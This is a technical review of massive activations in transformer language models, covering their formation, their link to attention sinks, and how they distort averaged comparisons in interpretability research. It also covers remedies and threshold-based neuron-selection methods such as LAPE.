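| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
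|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 101.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 172.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Results can differ greatly within a model family. Gemma 3 4B broke down, while Gemma 3 12B hardly changed. The size of the activations doesn't explain this, since all the Gemma 3 models had activations too large for fp16, and Owen and colleagues had to run them in 32-bit precision. Models whose activation magnitudes rise sharply, stay flat and then fall sharply tended to suffer more, but Owen and colleagues call this a weak pattern. Gemma 7B, for example, depended heavily on its massive activations even though its magnitudes spike in the last layer.

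OLMo-2-7B was the only model tested that showed no massive activations. Its predecessor, OLMo-7B, had them, and removing them raised its perplexity from 7.14 to 15,550.

Newer models don't all follow one pattern either. Qwen3 8B and 14B have the usual early rise and late fall. The largest activations in the Qwen3.5 models are only in the hundreds, so they may meet the threshold of 100 but not the required ratio of 1,000 to the median. Researchers who add a model to a comparison should therefore measure its extreme values rather than infer them from its family.

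### Formation in an early MLP block

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced how massive activations arise, mainly in Llama 2 7B. The process starts with attention. A token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. For this token, the attention block reduces to a fixed linear map. In the early layers, this map turns the token's vector towards a particular direction $s$, which triggers the next step. The vectors of full stops and line breaks turn towards $s$ in a similar way, because these tokens attend mostly to themselves in many early-layer attention heads.

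An early MLP block then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. For spike tokens in Llama 2 7B, SiLU returns nearly the same number it receives, so each neuron's gate-up product is approximately the product of two linear functions of the input. The block's output in residual coordinate $k$ then becomes a quadratic function of its normalised input $x$:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)_k \approx \sum_j v_{j,k}\,(w^{\text{gate}}_j \cdot x)(w^{\text{up}}_j \cdot x) = x^\top S_k\, x \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

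Here $v_{j,k}$ is entry $k$ of neuron $j$'s output vector, and $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that collects the weights. The last step holds because, for the coordinates with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ of $S_k$ is far larger than the others. The corresponding unit eigenvector is the trigger direction $s$.

The square makes the block very selective about direction. In Llama 2 7B, $x$ has 4,096 entries and RMSNorm gives it a length of 64. If $x$ points in a random direction, $(s \cdot x)^2$ is about 1 on average. If the cosine between $x$ and $s$ is 0.5, then $s \cdot x$ is 32 and its square is 1,024. The block's output for a token moderately aligned with the trigger direction is therefore about a thousand times as large as for an ordinary token.

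All the affected coordinates have nearly the same $s$ and differ only in $\lambda_k$, which explains why they spike together and in fixed proportions. It also fits their constant signs, because a square can't be negative. In Llama 2 7B, the two average values are +2,557 and −1,507.

After the amplifying block, the residual stream carries the values forward. The blocks in the middle of the model typically add amounts that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller in these coordinates, so the total hardly changes. One or a few blocks near the end then write values of about the same size and the opposite sign, which brings the coordinates back to a normal range. The blocks that do this vary between models.

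Massive activations can form without a gated MLP. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7B models from scratch with different designs and measured the largest activation in each. It was 3,818 with SwiGLU, 3,369 with a plain GELU block, 688 with a purely linear block and 637 with no MLP blocks. In the designs without a strong amplifier, the values built up over several layers.

### A single gating coordinate

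Of the six models tested, only Llama 2 7B roughly fits the assumption that SiLU passes its input through unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, compared the first token's gate values before and after SiLU. An exact match would give a cosine similarity of 1 and a length ratio of 1. The values were 0.97 and 0.81 for Llama 2 7B, but 0.23 and 0.16 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

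Mao and colleagues found a simpler trigger that doesn't need this assumption. In Llama 3.2 1B, the first token's normalised input to the amplifying block had a value of 8.8 in coordinate 894 and values below 2 everywhere else. To test whether this coordinate was responsible, they fed the block random vectors with the largest entry swapped into coordinate 894. This produced massive activations in the output, but swapping the largest entry into coordinate 0 or 1742 did not.

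The mathematics is short. Let $t$ be the value of the gating coordinate $i$. As $t$ becomes large and positive, SiLU passes through the neurons with a positive gate weight on that coordinate and shuts off those with a negative one. The output approaches

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx t^2 \sum_{j:\; w^{\text{gate}}_{j,i} > 0} w^{\text{gate}}_{j,i}\; w^{\text{up}}_{j,i}\; v_j$$

The result is still quadratic, but only some of the neurons contribute. The two accounts are compatible if the trigger direction $s$ lies mostly along the gating coordinate. This coordinate can differ from those that end up with massive activations. In Llama 2 7B, the gating coordinate is 310, while the massive activations appear in coordinates 1415 and 2533. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, QwQ-32B and Ministral 3 3B, the trigger is a large negative value instead.

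One result suggests that the first token's massive activations depend on more than one coordinate of its input. When Mao and colleagues overwrote coordinate 894 of the first token in ordinary sentences, later tokens kept giving that token about 89% of their attention for any replacement value above roughly −2.5. That range includes zero, which is typical of tokens that don't spike. The massive activations disappeared and the attention fell to 46% only at −7.5 and below. The other coordinates must therefore also push the block toward a spike, so it seems safer to say that coordinate 894 can switch the spike on or off than that it alone determines whether the spike occurs.

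### The neurons inside the amplifying block

Very few neurons produce the spike. In Llama 3.2 1B, neuron 1417 of the second layer accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients in the formula above, where a coefficient is the product of the gate weight, the up weight and the length of the output vector. In the other five models, Mao and colleagues identified two or three dominant neurons. The coefficient depends on the up weight and the output vector only through their product, so the arbitrary scaling of gated neurons cannot change which neurons have the largest coefficients.

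These neurons mostly detect spike tokens. They can look selective for a role if one condition has more line breaks than the other, or if the recording includes the first token in only one condition. They also look more extreme in the gate-up product than in the gate activation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the neurons' gate and up rows are almost parallel, so the product grows with the square of the input, while the gate activation grows only in proportion to it.

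If both rows give 20 on a spike token and 1 on an ordinary token, the gate activation is about 27 times larger on the spike token, and the gate-up product is almost 550 times larger. The block that cancels the spike has similarly large quadratic weights, so it probably has a few such neurons too.

In the layers between these blocks, RMSNorm keeps the size of the spike from affecting neurons, but it also shrinks everything else in the vector. If two coordinates have values of 2,557 and −1,507, normalisation reduces them to about 55 and −33, and reduces a coordinate of typical size from 0.2 to 0.004. The normalised vectors are then nearly the same for every spike token, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured cosines close to 1 between them. A middle-layer neuron therefore gives almost the same activation on the first token of any text, whatever the role.

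### Attention sinks and pre-norm design

The nearly constant vector makes spike tokens easy for attention heads to find. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights must add up to 1, even when none of those tokens is useful. Many heads put most of the weight on an attention sink, a token with little content that is usually the first one.

An attention head compares each token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to set the attention weights. The keys of spike tokens hardly vary, because they come from nearly the same normalised vector. A head can therefore learn queries that match this key and use spike tokens as a default target for attention. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrates on the spike tokens from layer 3 onwards, directly after the massive activations appear.

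Pre-norm design connects massive activations and attention sinks by letting large values build up in the residual stream and then turning them into the constant vector that the heads can use. To test whether one can exist without the other, Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a Llama-style 7B model and trained each version on 100 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if one position in the first half of a 64-token text received more than 30% of the attention on average.

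| Training setup | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The variant with input normalisation only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| A bounded function in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
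| No training loss on the first 1,024 positions | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The three changes to normalisation reduced the largest activation by a factor of 7 to 41, left the attention sinks in place and did not make the model worse. This is good evidence that sinks don't require massive activations. The version with normalised queries and keys follows the design of OLMo 3, and a similar design may be why OLMo-2-7B has no massive activations. Gating the attention output removed nearly all of the sinks and massive activations, so that result doesn't show whether one can occur without the other.

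The evidence in the other direction is weaker. When models were trained without loss on the first 1,024 positions, attention sinks became much rarer while the largest activation grew tenfold. But sinks were counted only in the first 64 tokens of a text, where these models were never trained to predict anything. Their attention at those positions may not reflect how they attend later in a long text.

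### Why training produces such large values

Since normalisation hides a vector's length from the blocks, it is not obvious why training should make one token's vector so long. Chen, Lin and Yao looked for the reason in the backward pass, in which training works out how each part of the model should change. If many later tokens attend to token $s$, their gradients all flow back to it:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\, \mathrm{value}_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t$$

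Here $L$ is the loss, $\mathrm{value}_s$ is the vector that token $s$ passes on through the attention head, $a_{ts}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at the head's output for token $t$. In most of the models examined, the first token's gradient was typically 10 to 100 times the average for other early tokens. RMSNorm weakens a gradient roughly in proportion to the length of the vector it normalised, so a very long vector limits how much of this concentrated gradient reaches the earlier layers.

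If this explanation is right, weakening the gradient by other means should make massive activations unnecessary. Chen, Lin and Yao tested this with a modification that shrinks small value vectors, which sink tokens tend to have, and the gradients that pass through them. In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, the first token's gradient fell from about 40 times the average to 5.6 times. Massive activations became much smaller, but the attention sinks remained. The modification also changes the forward pass, so they trained another version in which it affected only the gradients, and the result was similar. That control makes the explanation fairly convincing, at least for small Llama-like models.

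The gradient account explains why the vector grows long, but not what limits its length. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* found that weight decay largely sets this limit. Over a range of settings, the peak magnitude was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the decay coefficient, so four times the weight decay would halve it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the same tendency in their 7B model, where the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 12,275 when they turned weight decay off. Two models with the same architecture can therefore have massive activations of very different sizes because they were trained with different weight decay.

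The same paper also questions whether the largest coordinate is special. Removing it from the spike token changed the token's root-mean-square magnitude by only about 5%, and the gradient followed that overall magnitude whichever large coordinate was removed. The model was small and had no clear gap between its largest values, so this may not hold for Llama 2 7B, where two coordinates account for nearly all of the vector's length.

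### Clamping the coordinates in trained models

Training new models shows that sinks can form without massive activations, but in a model that already has both, the sinks may still depend on the massive activations. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning in the Attention Propagator*, tested this in three trained models. Li held the three coordinates with the largest massive activations at zero or at their median, on every token and after every layer, and measured how much attention went to the first token.

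| Model | Normalisation | Attention to the first token, unchanged | With three coordinates clamped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | LayerNorm | 0.547 | 0.550 |
| Pythia-410m | LayerNorm | 0.640 | 0.713 |
| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | 0.675 | 0.049 |

The sink almost vanished in Llama 3 8B and attention spread to other tokens, but the sink remained in GPT-2 and Pythia. Massive activations therefore cause the sink in Llama 3 8B, while GPT-2 and Pythia must produce it in some other way, even though their massive activations appear one or two layers before it. A result from one model therefore can't establish the direction of causation in the others.

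Li attributes the difference to architecture, since Llama uses RMSNorm and applies rotary position encoding to the whole of each head, while the other two models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. This is plausible, but three models are too few to isolate the cause, because Llama 3 8B is also about twenty times the size of Pythia-410m and has a gated MLP. The experiment also covered only eight texts.

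Clamping raised the loss in all three models, from between 3.2 and 3.8 to between 8.3 and 14.1, while clamping random coordinates added at most 0.18. Owen and colleagues set GPT-2's massive activations to zero with hardly any effect, but their intervention was narrower. They changed only the massive values, at the layer where these first appear, and later layers could build them up again. Li fixed whole coordinates on all tokens and at every layer, which also removes any ordinary information those coordinates carry on the other tokens. The higher loss in GPT-2 therefore doesn't prove that the model depends on its massive activations.

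## How massive activations distort averages and rankings

Many studies compare roles by averaging each residual coordinate over the tokens of a prompt. If one token has a massive activation, that activation can dominate the average, which then depends mostly on the prompt's length. A difference in prompt length can therefore look like a difference between roles.

### The effect of prompt length

Let $M$ be a coordinate's value on the spike token, $m$ its average on the other tokens and $T$ the number of tokens. The coordinate's average over the prompt is

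$$\bar h = \frac{M + (T-1)\,m}{T}$$

Suppose that $M$ is 10,000 and $m$ is 0. The average is 200 for a 50-token prompt and 125 for an 80-token prompt, a difference of 75, even though the coordinate behaves identically in both. In an ordinary coordinate, a real effect of the role might be a shift of 0.5, so a ranking by raw difference would place the coordinate with the massive activation far above the one that responds to the role.

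The largest massive activation in Llama 2 7B has a mean value of 2,557. At that value, it adds 51 to the average over a 50-token prompt and 32 to the average over an 80-token prompt. The difference of 19 is almost 100 times the median magnitude in that layer.

When both prompts open with the same token, its massive activation is the same in both, and the whole difference comes from dividing by a different $T$. Describing a role usually makes a prompt longer than a neutral one, so the shift tends to go in the same direction for every role.

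The average also depends on how many spike tokens the prompt contains. In a model that also has massive activations on the first line break, replacing an ordinary token in the 50-token prompt with a line break would raise the average from 200 to about 400.

Studies of semantic roles average over selected words instead of whole prompts, but an English agent is often the first word. If 5% of the agent tokens come first in their text and none of the patient tokens do, a first-token spike of 10,000 adds 500 to the agent average and nothing to the patient average.

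*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with parts of speech. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few learned features, on layer 30 of Llama 3 8B. Most of their controlled sentences began with "I", as in "I see the dog", and some features that looked like pronoun features were actually responding to the first token. When the researchers began the sentences with a different kind of word, these features activated on that word instead.

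### Why standardising the averages doesn't help

Z-scoring, a common way to put coordinates on one scale, subtracts a coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the role prompts have about 80 tokens and the neutral ones about 50, with a standard deviation of 2 tokens in each group. The averages in the spike coordinate then have a standard deviation of about 3 for the role prompts and 8 for the neutral ones. The difference of 75 between the two groups' means is about 12 standard deviations, so the coordinate looks extremely selective.

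Z-scoring fails here because it corrects for scale, while the length difference is systematic. If lengths within each group varied by 10 tokens instead of 2, the score would fall to roughly 2.5. But many studies ask the same questions with and without the role, and adding 30 tokens lowers the average for every question, so a paired test would find a perfectly consistent effect.

Computing the standard deviation over both groups together doesn't solve the problem either. This caps the z-scored difference at 2 when the groups are the same size, but the spike coordinate still reaches 1.97.

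Dropping the spike token removes the problem. The remaining 49 and 79 tokens both average 0 in this coordinate, so the difference between the averages is 0.

### Finding the tokens to drop

Deleting the first position from the data isn't always enough. Owen and colleagues found that Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B showed massive activations on a test sentence only when it began with a start-of-text marker. The Gemma 3 models had them either way, but much smaller ones without the marker. If software adds the marker in only one condition, it creates a difference unrelated to the role. Leaving the marker out worsened perplexity in all the Gemma models they tested, so it is better to keep it in every input and exclude it from the average.

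Chat models have their own special tokens, such as the marker that opens each turn. *Breaking the Block* (2025) lists the sparse autoencoder features that respond most strongly to special tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On the turn-opening marker, one feature had an average activation of 132.5, and the next largest average was 2.0. Because the marker recurs every turn, the average can't show whether later occurrences are extreme too, so researchers need to check them separately.

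*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that massive activations in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 grow with model size and are present in the representation of every token. Dropping one token would not remove them. A value that is the same on every token has the same average for any $T$, so it doesn't cause the length problem. A value that varies is a problem, because a 1% change in a value of 10,000 is 100, far more than most coordinates could change by.

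### The study of medical roles

Liang and colleagues averaged hidden states over tokens in their study of clinical roles, so their results may be open to this problem. For each layer $l$, they computed

$$\Delta_l = \left|\,\mathrm{mean}_T(h_l^{\text{role}}) - \mathrm{mean}_T(h_l^{\text{base}})\,\right|$$

where $h_l$ contains the residual coordinates of all $T$ tokens. They averaged $\Delta_l$ over the coordinates, kept the four layers with the highest result and, in their main test, set the top 5% of coordinates in each to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 residual coordinates, this is about 179 per layer. A difference of 75 in a single coordinate would raise the layer's average by 0.02, as much as a shift of 0.02 in every coordinate, so a spike could affect the choice of layers as well.

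They ran this test on the 7B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, masking lowered the 32B model's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points for the resident role, 6.0 for the medical student and 4.6 for the Chinese doctor. They also masked one role's coordinates while the model played another. Swapping the student's and the resident's coordinates made no significant difference (p = 0.317 in the 14B model and 0.362 in the 32B model). They conclude, partly from these results, that the model has no role-specific pathways.

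But their score could have picked mostly the same coordinates for every role. Massive activations would fill only a few of the 179 places. Many of the others could go to coordinates that are large on most tokens, because a small relative change in a large value is still a large raw change. If the student's and the resident's sets are nearly identical, masking either set would do about the same damage, even if the model also has role-specific units that the score missed.

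Liang and colleagues don't test this inference. The simplest test would be to count the coordinates the sets share. Two random sets of 179 would share about nine. If these sets shared 170, the cross-masking result would be almost inevitable. Their comparison with randomly chosen coordinates can't confirm or rule out the inference, because a random 5% of a layer's coordinates has only a one in twenty chance of including any given massive coordinate.

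Whether the averages include the first token also matters. The formula covers all $T$ tokens, and the paper doesn't mention excluding any. The released code could handle tokens differently, however, so anyone building on the result should check the code.

The size of the accuracy drop is also evidence, but it is hard to interpret. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama 2 7B to zero, its average accuracy on five question-answering tasks fell from 69% to 37%. The drops in Qwen2.5-32B are much smaller, at about 5 points. The masked sets may not have included massive activations in layers where they matter, or this model may depend on them less. However, a separate table in the medical study lists a drop of 46 points on MedQA for the same setting of four layers and 5%. That would fit a collapse like Llama 2 7B's much better, and the paper contains no explanation for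 the discrepancy.

The study's main accuracy results don't depend on the score, because they compare answers from unmodified models. On MedQA and MedMCQA, another exam dataset, role prompts changed accuracy by less than 2 points relative to no role or an irrelevant sentence. Qwen2.5-72B was slightly more accurate when prompted as a medical student (72.3%) than as an expert doctor (70.7%). This is good evidence that the role prompts don't improve medical reasoning, even if the masking is flawed.

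### Similarity scores

Liang and colleagues also report that hidden states are very similar across roles, with CKA similarity scores of 0.96 to 1.00. A few large coordinates can dominate such scores. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) measured how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine similarity between random words in four older models. In one layer of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity.

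They then removed the most influential coordinate and computed the similarities again. In layer 11 of BERT, the new values explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones, so the original similarities had depended mostly on one coordinate out of 768. A coordinate that dominates similarity may still have little effect on the model's output. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the last layer's dominant coordinates hardly changed the predictions.

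The usual version of CKA measures the similarity between examples within each condition by their dot products, then compares these similarities across conditions. Large coordinates contribute most to a dot product, so high CKA across roles may only mean that the same few coordinates dominate under every role.

Massive activations could also have distorted the medical study's evidence that role differences fade in deep layers. Liang and colleagues averaged the hidden states over tokens, normalised them into probability distributions and measured the distance between the distributions. If they used a softmax, which exponentiates every entry, a coordinate with an average of 125 could receive nearly all the probability under every role. The distance would then be close to zero whatever the other coordinates' values.

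### A measured case: sparse autoencoders

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much large constant values can hide a signal. They were studying why many autoencoder features are "dead", meaning that they never activate on any input. With the same settings, almost no features were dead for GPT-2, but 72% were dead for AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

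Each feature $i$ takes a weighted sum of the activation vector $x$, with weights $w_i$. This sum splits into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

$$w_i \cdot x = w_i \cdot \mu + w_i \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation vector. In their example, one coordinate is always about 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If a feature has a weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate, the constant part is +10 and the feature is always on, while a weight of −0.01 keeps it always off. Only features with almost no weight on that coordinate can respond to the rest of the input.

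Simon and colleagues measured the severity of the problem as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each coordinate. For features that a ReLU switches off, they derived the share that is dead before training:

$$P(\text{dead}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 samples. The formula gives almost no dead features for $\gamma = 1$, about 30% for $\gamma = 8$ and close to 50% for very large values. More features die in autoencoders that keep only the $k$ largest on each input, because the same features are repeatedly among the top $k$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that died because of ReLU and 0.89 with the share that died because of the top-$k$ selection.

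An autoencoder's bias can learn to subtract the offset, but it learns slowly. On artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75–90% of features were still dead after two million training steps.

The solution was to start by subtracting the centre of the activations, which reduced the initial share of dead features from 83% to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. The surviving features were also more useful, as the ESM3 autoencoder with 8,192 features captured 127 known biological concepts, up from 73.

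Centring failed for one model, the DNA model Evo1, at its usual test layer. 73% of the features were still dead at the start because four of the 4,096 directions contained 99% of the variance. Whitening, which gives all directions the same variance, removed the remaining dead features.

Language models had much milder offsets in these tests, and centring changed little for GPT-2 and Pythia. The result therefore strongly supports the mechanism, but not the claim that the problem is as large in language models.

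Centring also wouldn't fix the prompt-length example, because subtracting the same constant from both prompt averages leaves their difference at 75. Centring helps when every token has the offset and the analysis uses a similarity score or a fixed threshold, but not when the spike is on one token and the analysis compares averages.

### Remedies and their costs

The following table shows the results of applying several remedies to the 50-token neutral prompt and the 80-token role prompt. The role has no effect on the spike coordinate and shifts an ordinary coordinate by 0.5. The ordinary coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 over tokens, and the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates of about that scale.

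| Treatment | Difference in the spike coordinate | Difference in the ordinary coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 75 | 0.5 |
| First token excluded | 0 | 0.5 |
| Median over tokens | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean without the top and bottom 5% of tokens | 0 | 0.5 |
| Values limited to between −10 and 10 | 0.075 | 0.5 |
| RMSNorm before averaging | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Z-score for each token, then average | 0.06 | 0.5 |
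| Average, then z-score (lengths vary by 2 tokens) | 12 | 3.9 |

**Excluding spike tokens** is usually the best first step. If the first token is the same in every prompt, it can't carry information about the role, so excluding it loses nothing. Excluding punctuation or words like "and" loses some information. Different tokens spike in different models, so a comparison should exclude from every model any token type that spikes in at least one. Otherwise, the models' averages would cover different parts of the text.

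**Medians and trimmed means** don't require a list of spike tokens, but they can hide neurons that rarely respond. Suppose a neuron has a value of 10 on 10% of tokens under the role and on 2% without it, and a value of zero on all other tokens. Its mean rises from 0.2 to 1 under the role, but its median is zero in both conditions. A mean that excludes the top and bottom 5% of values would keep only part of the difference.

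Whether a median helps also depends on what it is taken over. *Steering Awareness* (2025) includes a method that replaces the mean of activation vectors with their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This limits the influence of a few unusual vectors. But the length effect would remain if the method were applied to prompt averages, because every prompt contains a spike and none of the averages is unusual.

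**Clipping** values keeps every token but requires choosing a limit. A limit of 10 may be far above ordinary values in one model but within their range in another, so a quantile of each coordinate's values is safer than a fixed number. Clipping also flattens genuine strong responses.

Some papers use "clipping" to mean removing coordinates. Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021), in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, "clipped" one coordinate in BERT and two in RoBERTa by setting them to zero in the recorded vectors. They then used cosine similarity to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. The best accuracy rose from 67.5% to 68.4% in BERT and from 69.0% to 69.9% in RoBERTa. These gains are small, and Luo and colleagues chose the best layer and threshold on the same data they used to measure accuracy. Removing coordinates also discards any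 role information they carry on ordinary tokens.

A related method subtracts the mean and removes the directions with the most variance. Timkey and van Schijndel found that its results depended heavily on how many directions they removed. In role comparisons, the method could also remove a strong persona effect, if that effect is one of those directions.

Standardising each coordinate over individual tokens worked best in their tests. It brought word similarities closer to human judgements in nearly all layers of the four models. Subtracting only the mean was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. Converting values to ranks also helped, though often less.

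For role comparisons, it is better to exclude spike tokens before standardising. If they are included, standardising shrinks the false effect they create, but it also hides a real effect in the same coordinate. In the prompt-length example, the spike raises the coordinate's standard deviation over tokens to about 1,230, so a real shift of 0.5 on the other tokens would be only 0.0004 standard deviations.

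**Recording after normalisation** limits how large a spike can be. In a vector with 4,096 entries, RMSNorm allows no entry above 64 before the learned gains are applied. In the table, this still leaves a false difference of 0.48, about as large as the real one. OSU NLP Group's *bird mae debugging* reports that recording after LayerNorm suppressed an outlier and let an autoencoder train normally. In ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that normalisation reduced dead features to about 20%, but the autoencoder captured fewer biological concepts than one trained without it.

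**Recording MLP neurons** instead of residual coordinates has a similar benefit, because the neurons' input is already normalised. *DPN-LE* (2026) takes this approach to personality traits in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It selects neurons by both the difference in standard deviations and the size of the activation, and controls the trait by changing only 0.5% of neurons. However, MLP recordings show only what the MLP blocks add to the residual stream, so they miss role information that attention adds.

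The few MLP neurons that produce spikes also take extreme values on the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) compared the first token with the others inside the MLP blocks and found that the gap peaked in the same layer for all three weight matrices. A study that averages neuron activations over whole prompts should therefore exclude spike tokens too.

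## Deciding when a neuron is active: zero, a fixed value or a quantile

Another way to limit the effect of extreme values is to ignore their size and count how often a neuron is active. In a 50-token prompt, a single spike token can change the neuron's activation rate by at most 2 percentage points. But counting requires an activation threshold, and the results depend heavily on it. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons specific to one language, once by counting values above zero and once by comparing the full range of values. Only 989 of the 6,570 neurons selected were found by both methods.

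### Why zero

A ReLU neuron with a negative input adds nothing to the residual stream, so calling it inactive makes sense. SiLU and GELU multiply their input by a positive number, so a neuron with a negative input has a negative output and still contributes. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Choenni et al., 2025) notes that SiLU's output is above zero exactly when its input, the pre-activation, is above zero.

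In a gated MLP, zero therefore marks where a neuron's activation changes sign, not where the neuron stops contributing. Suppose a neuron's up branch is 4 on two tokens, and its gate activation is 0.05 on the first and −0.25 on the second. The neuron adds 0.2 times its output vector on the first token and −1 times that vector on the second. With a threshold of zero, it counts as active only on the first token, where its contribution is five times smaller.

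A threshold of zero counts most gate activations in Llama-3.1-8B as inactive, because only about 25% of them are positive. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning et al., 2025) describes the focus on positive values as a carryover from when models used ReLU.

A threshold of zero does have practical advantages. Researchers don't have to estimate it from a sample of text, and rescaling can't move a gate activation across it. A fixed value such as 0.8 has no natural meaning, and it isn't equally strict in every model, as the averages for Llama and Qwen showed.

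### LAPE: activation rates and their entropy

The best-known method based on a threshold of zero is LAPE, short for language activation probability entropy. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, developed it for languages, but role conditions can take their place. The method starts with neuron $j$'s activation rate in each language $k$, which is the share of tokens on which its gate activation $a_j$ is positive. It then divides each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all languages, and computes the entropy of the resulting shares:

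$$p_j^k = P(a_j > 0 \mid k), \qquad \tilde p_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{m} p_j^m}, \qquad \mathrm{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k \tilde p_j^k \ln \tilde p_j^k$$

The entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the total, and reaches its maximum when all the rates are equal. With four languages, the maximum is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. Here are four invented neurons:

| Neuron | English | French | Spanish | Chinese | LAPE |
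|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4% | 60% | 12% | 4% | 0.80 |
| D | 0.4% | 6% | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.80 |
| E | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 1.21 |
| F | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.39 |

Neuron C's rates add up to 80%, so its shares are 0.05, 0.75, 0.15 and 0.05, and their entropy is 0.80. Neuron D's rates are a tenth of C's, but its shares and entropy are the same. Without a further rule, LAPE would select many neurons that are rarely active.

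E is rarely active in English and usually active in the other three languages. This gap of 80 percentage points is larger than any gap between C's rates, yet E has a much less selective score, because entropy is low only when a neuron's activity is concentrated in few languages, and E's is spread across three. F is positive on every token, so it gets the least selective score possible. Its score would be the same if its values averaged 5 in French and 1 in the other languages.

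Tang and colleagues ran LAPE on three sizes of Llama 2 and on BLOOM, an older multilingual model, using 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. They selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. When they switched off the Chinese neurons in Llama 2 70B, GPT-4's average grade for the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 on a ten-point scale. The grade for its French answers fell less, from 4.19 to 3.56.

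They also tried replacing the rates with average activation values. Switching off the neurons chosen this way did more damage to other languages; for instance, removing the Indonesian set also harmed Spanish. This is some evidence in favour of using rates, though the comparison may not be quite fair to averages, because an average gate activation can be negative and entropy can only be calculated from non-negative shares.

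### The 95th-percentile filter

To remove neurons like D, Tang and colleagues required a neuron's activation rate to exceed a minimum in at least one language. They set this minimum at the 95th percentile of all activation rates, which was 0.515 in Llama 2 70B. In *lsn-analysis / identify.py*, a public script for LAPE, the percentile pools the rates of every layer, neuron and language. From the neurons that pass this filter, the script selects those with the lowest entropy until it has 1% of all neurons. With seven languages, between 5% and 35% of neurons can pass, depending on how many languages each one exceeds the minimum in. The script therefore selects between a fifth and about a thirty-fifth of the neurons that pass.

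Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and two sizes of Aya-Expanse, and kept the 1% to 5% of neurons with the lowest scores. They describe two filters. The first excludes neurons that don't exceed a 95th percentile in any language. The second assigns a neuron to a language only if its rate in that language exceeds a 95th percentile. They describe the first percentile as one of "all activations", which could mean values or rates, but the public script uses rates for both. If the two percentiles are the same, the second filter can't remove any neuron that passed the first and only determines which languages it is assigned to.

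A neuron can belong to several languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set. Tibetan has the most neurons of the languages for which Gurgurov and colleagues give counts, with 1,492 against 681 for Chinese. They suggest that complex scripts need dedicated neurons. Measuring the activation rate per token may also contribute. If a tokeniser splits Tibetan into small fragments, a neuron that responds to such fragments will be active on much of the text. Models from different developers usually have different tokenisers, so their rates could also differ for this reason.

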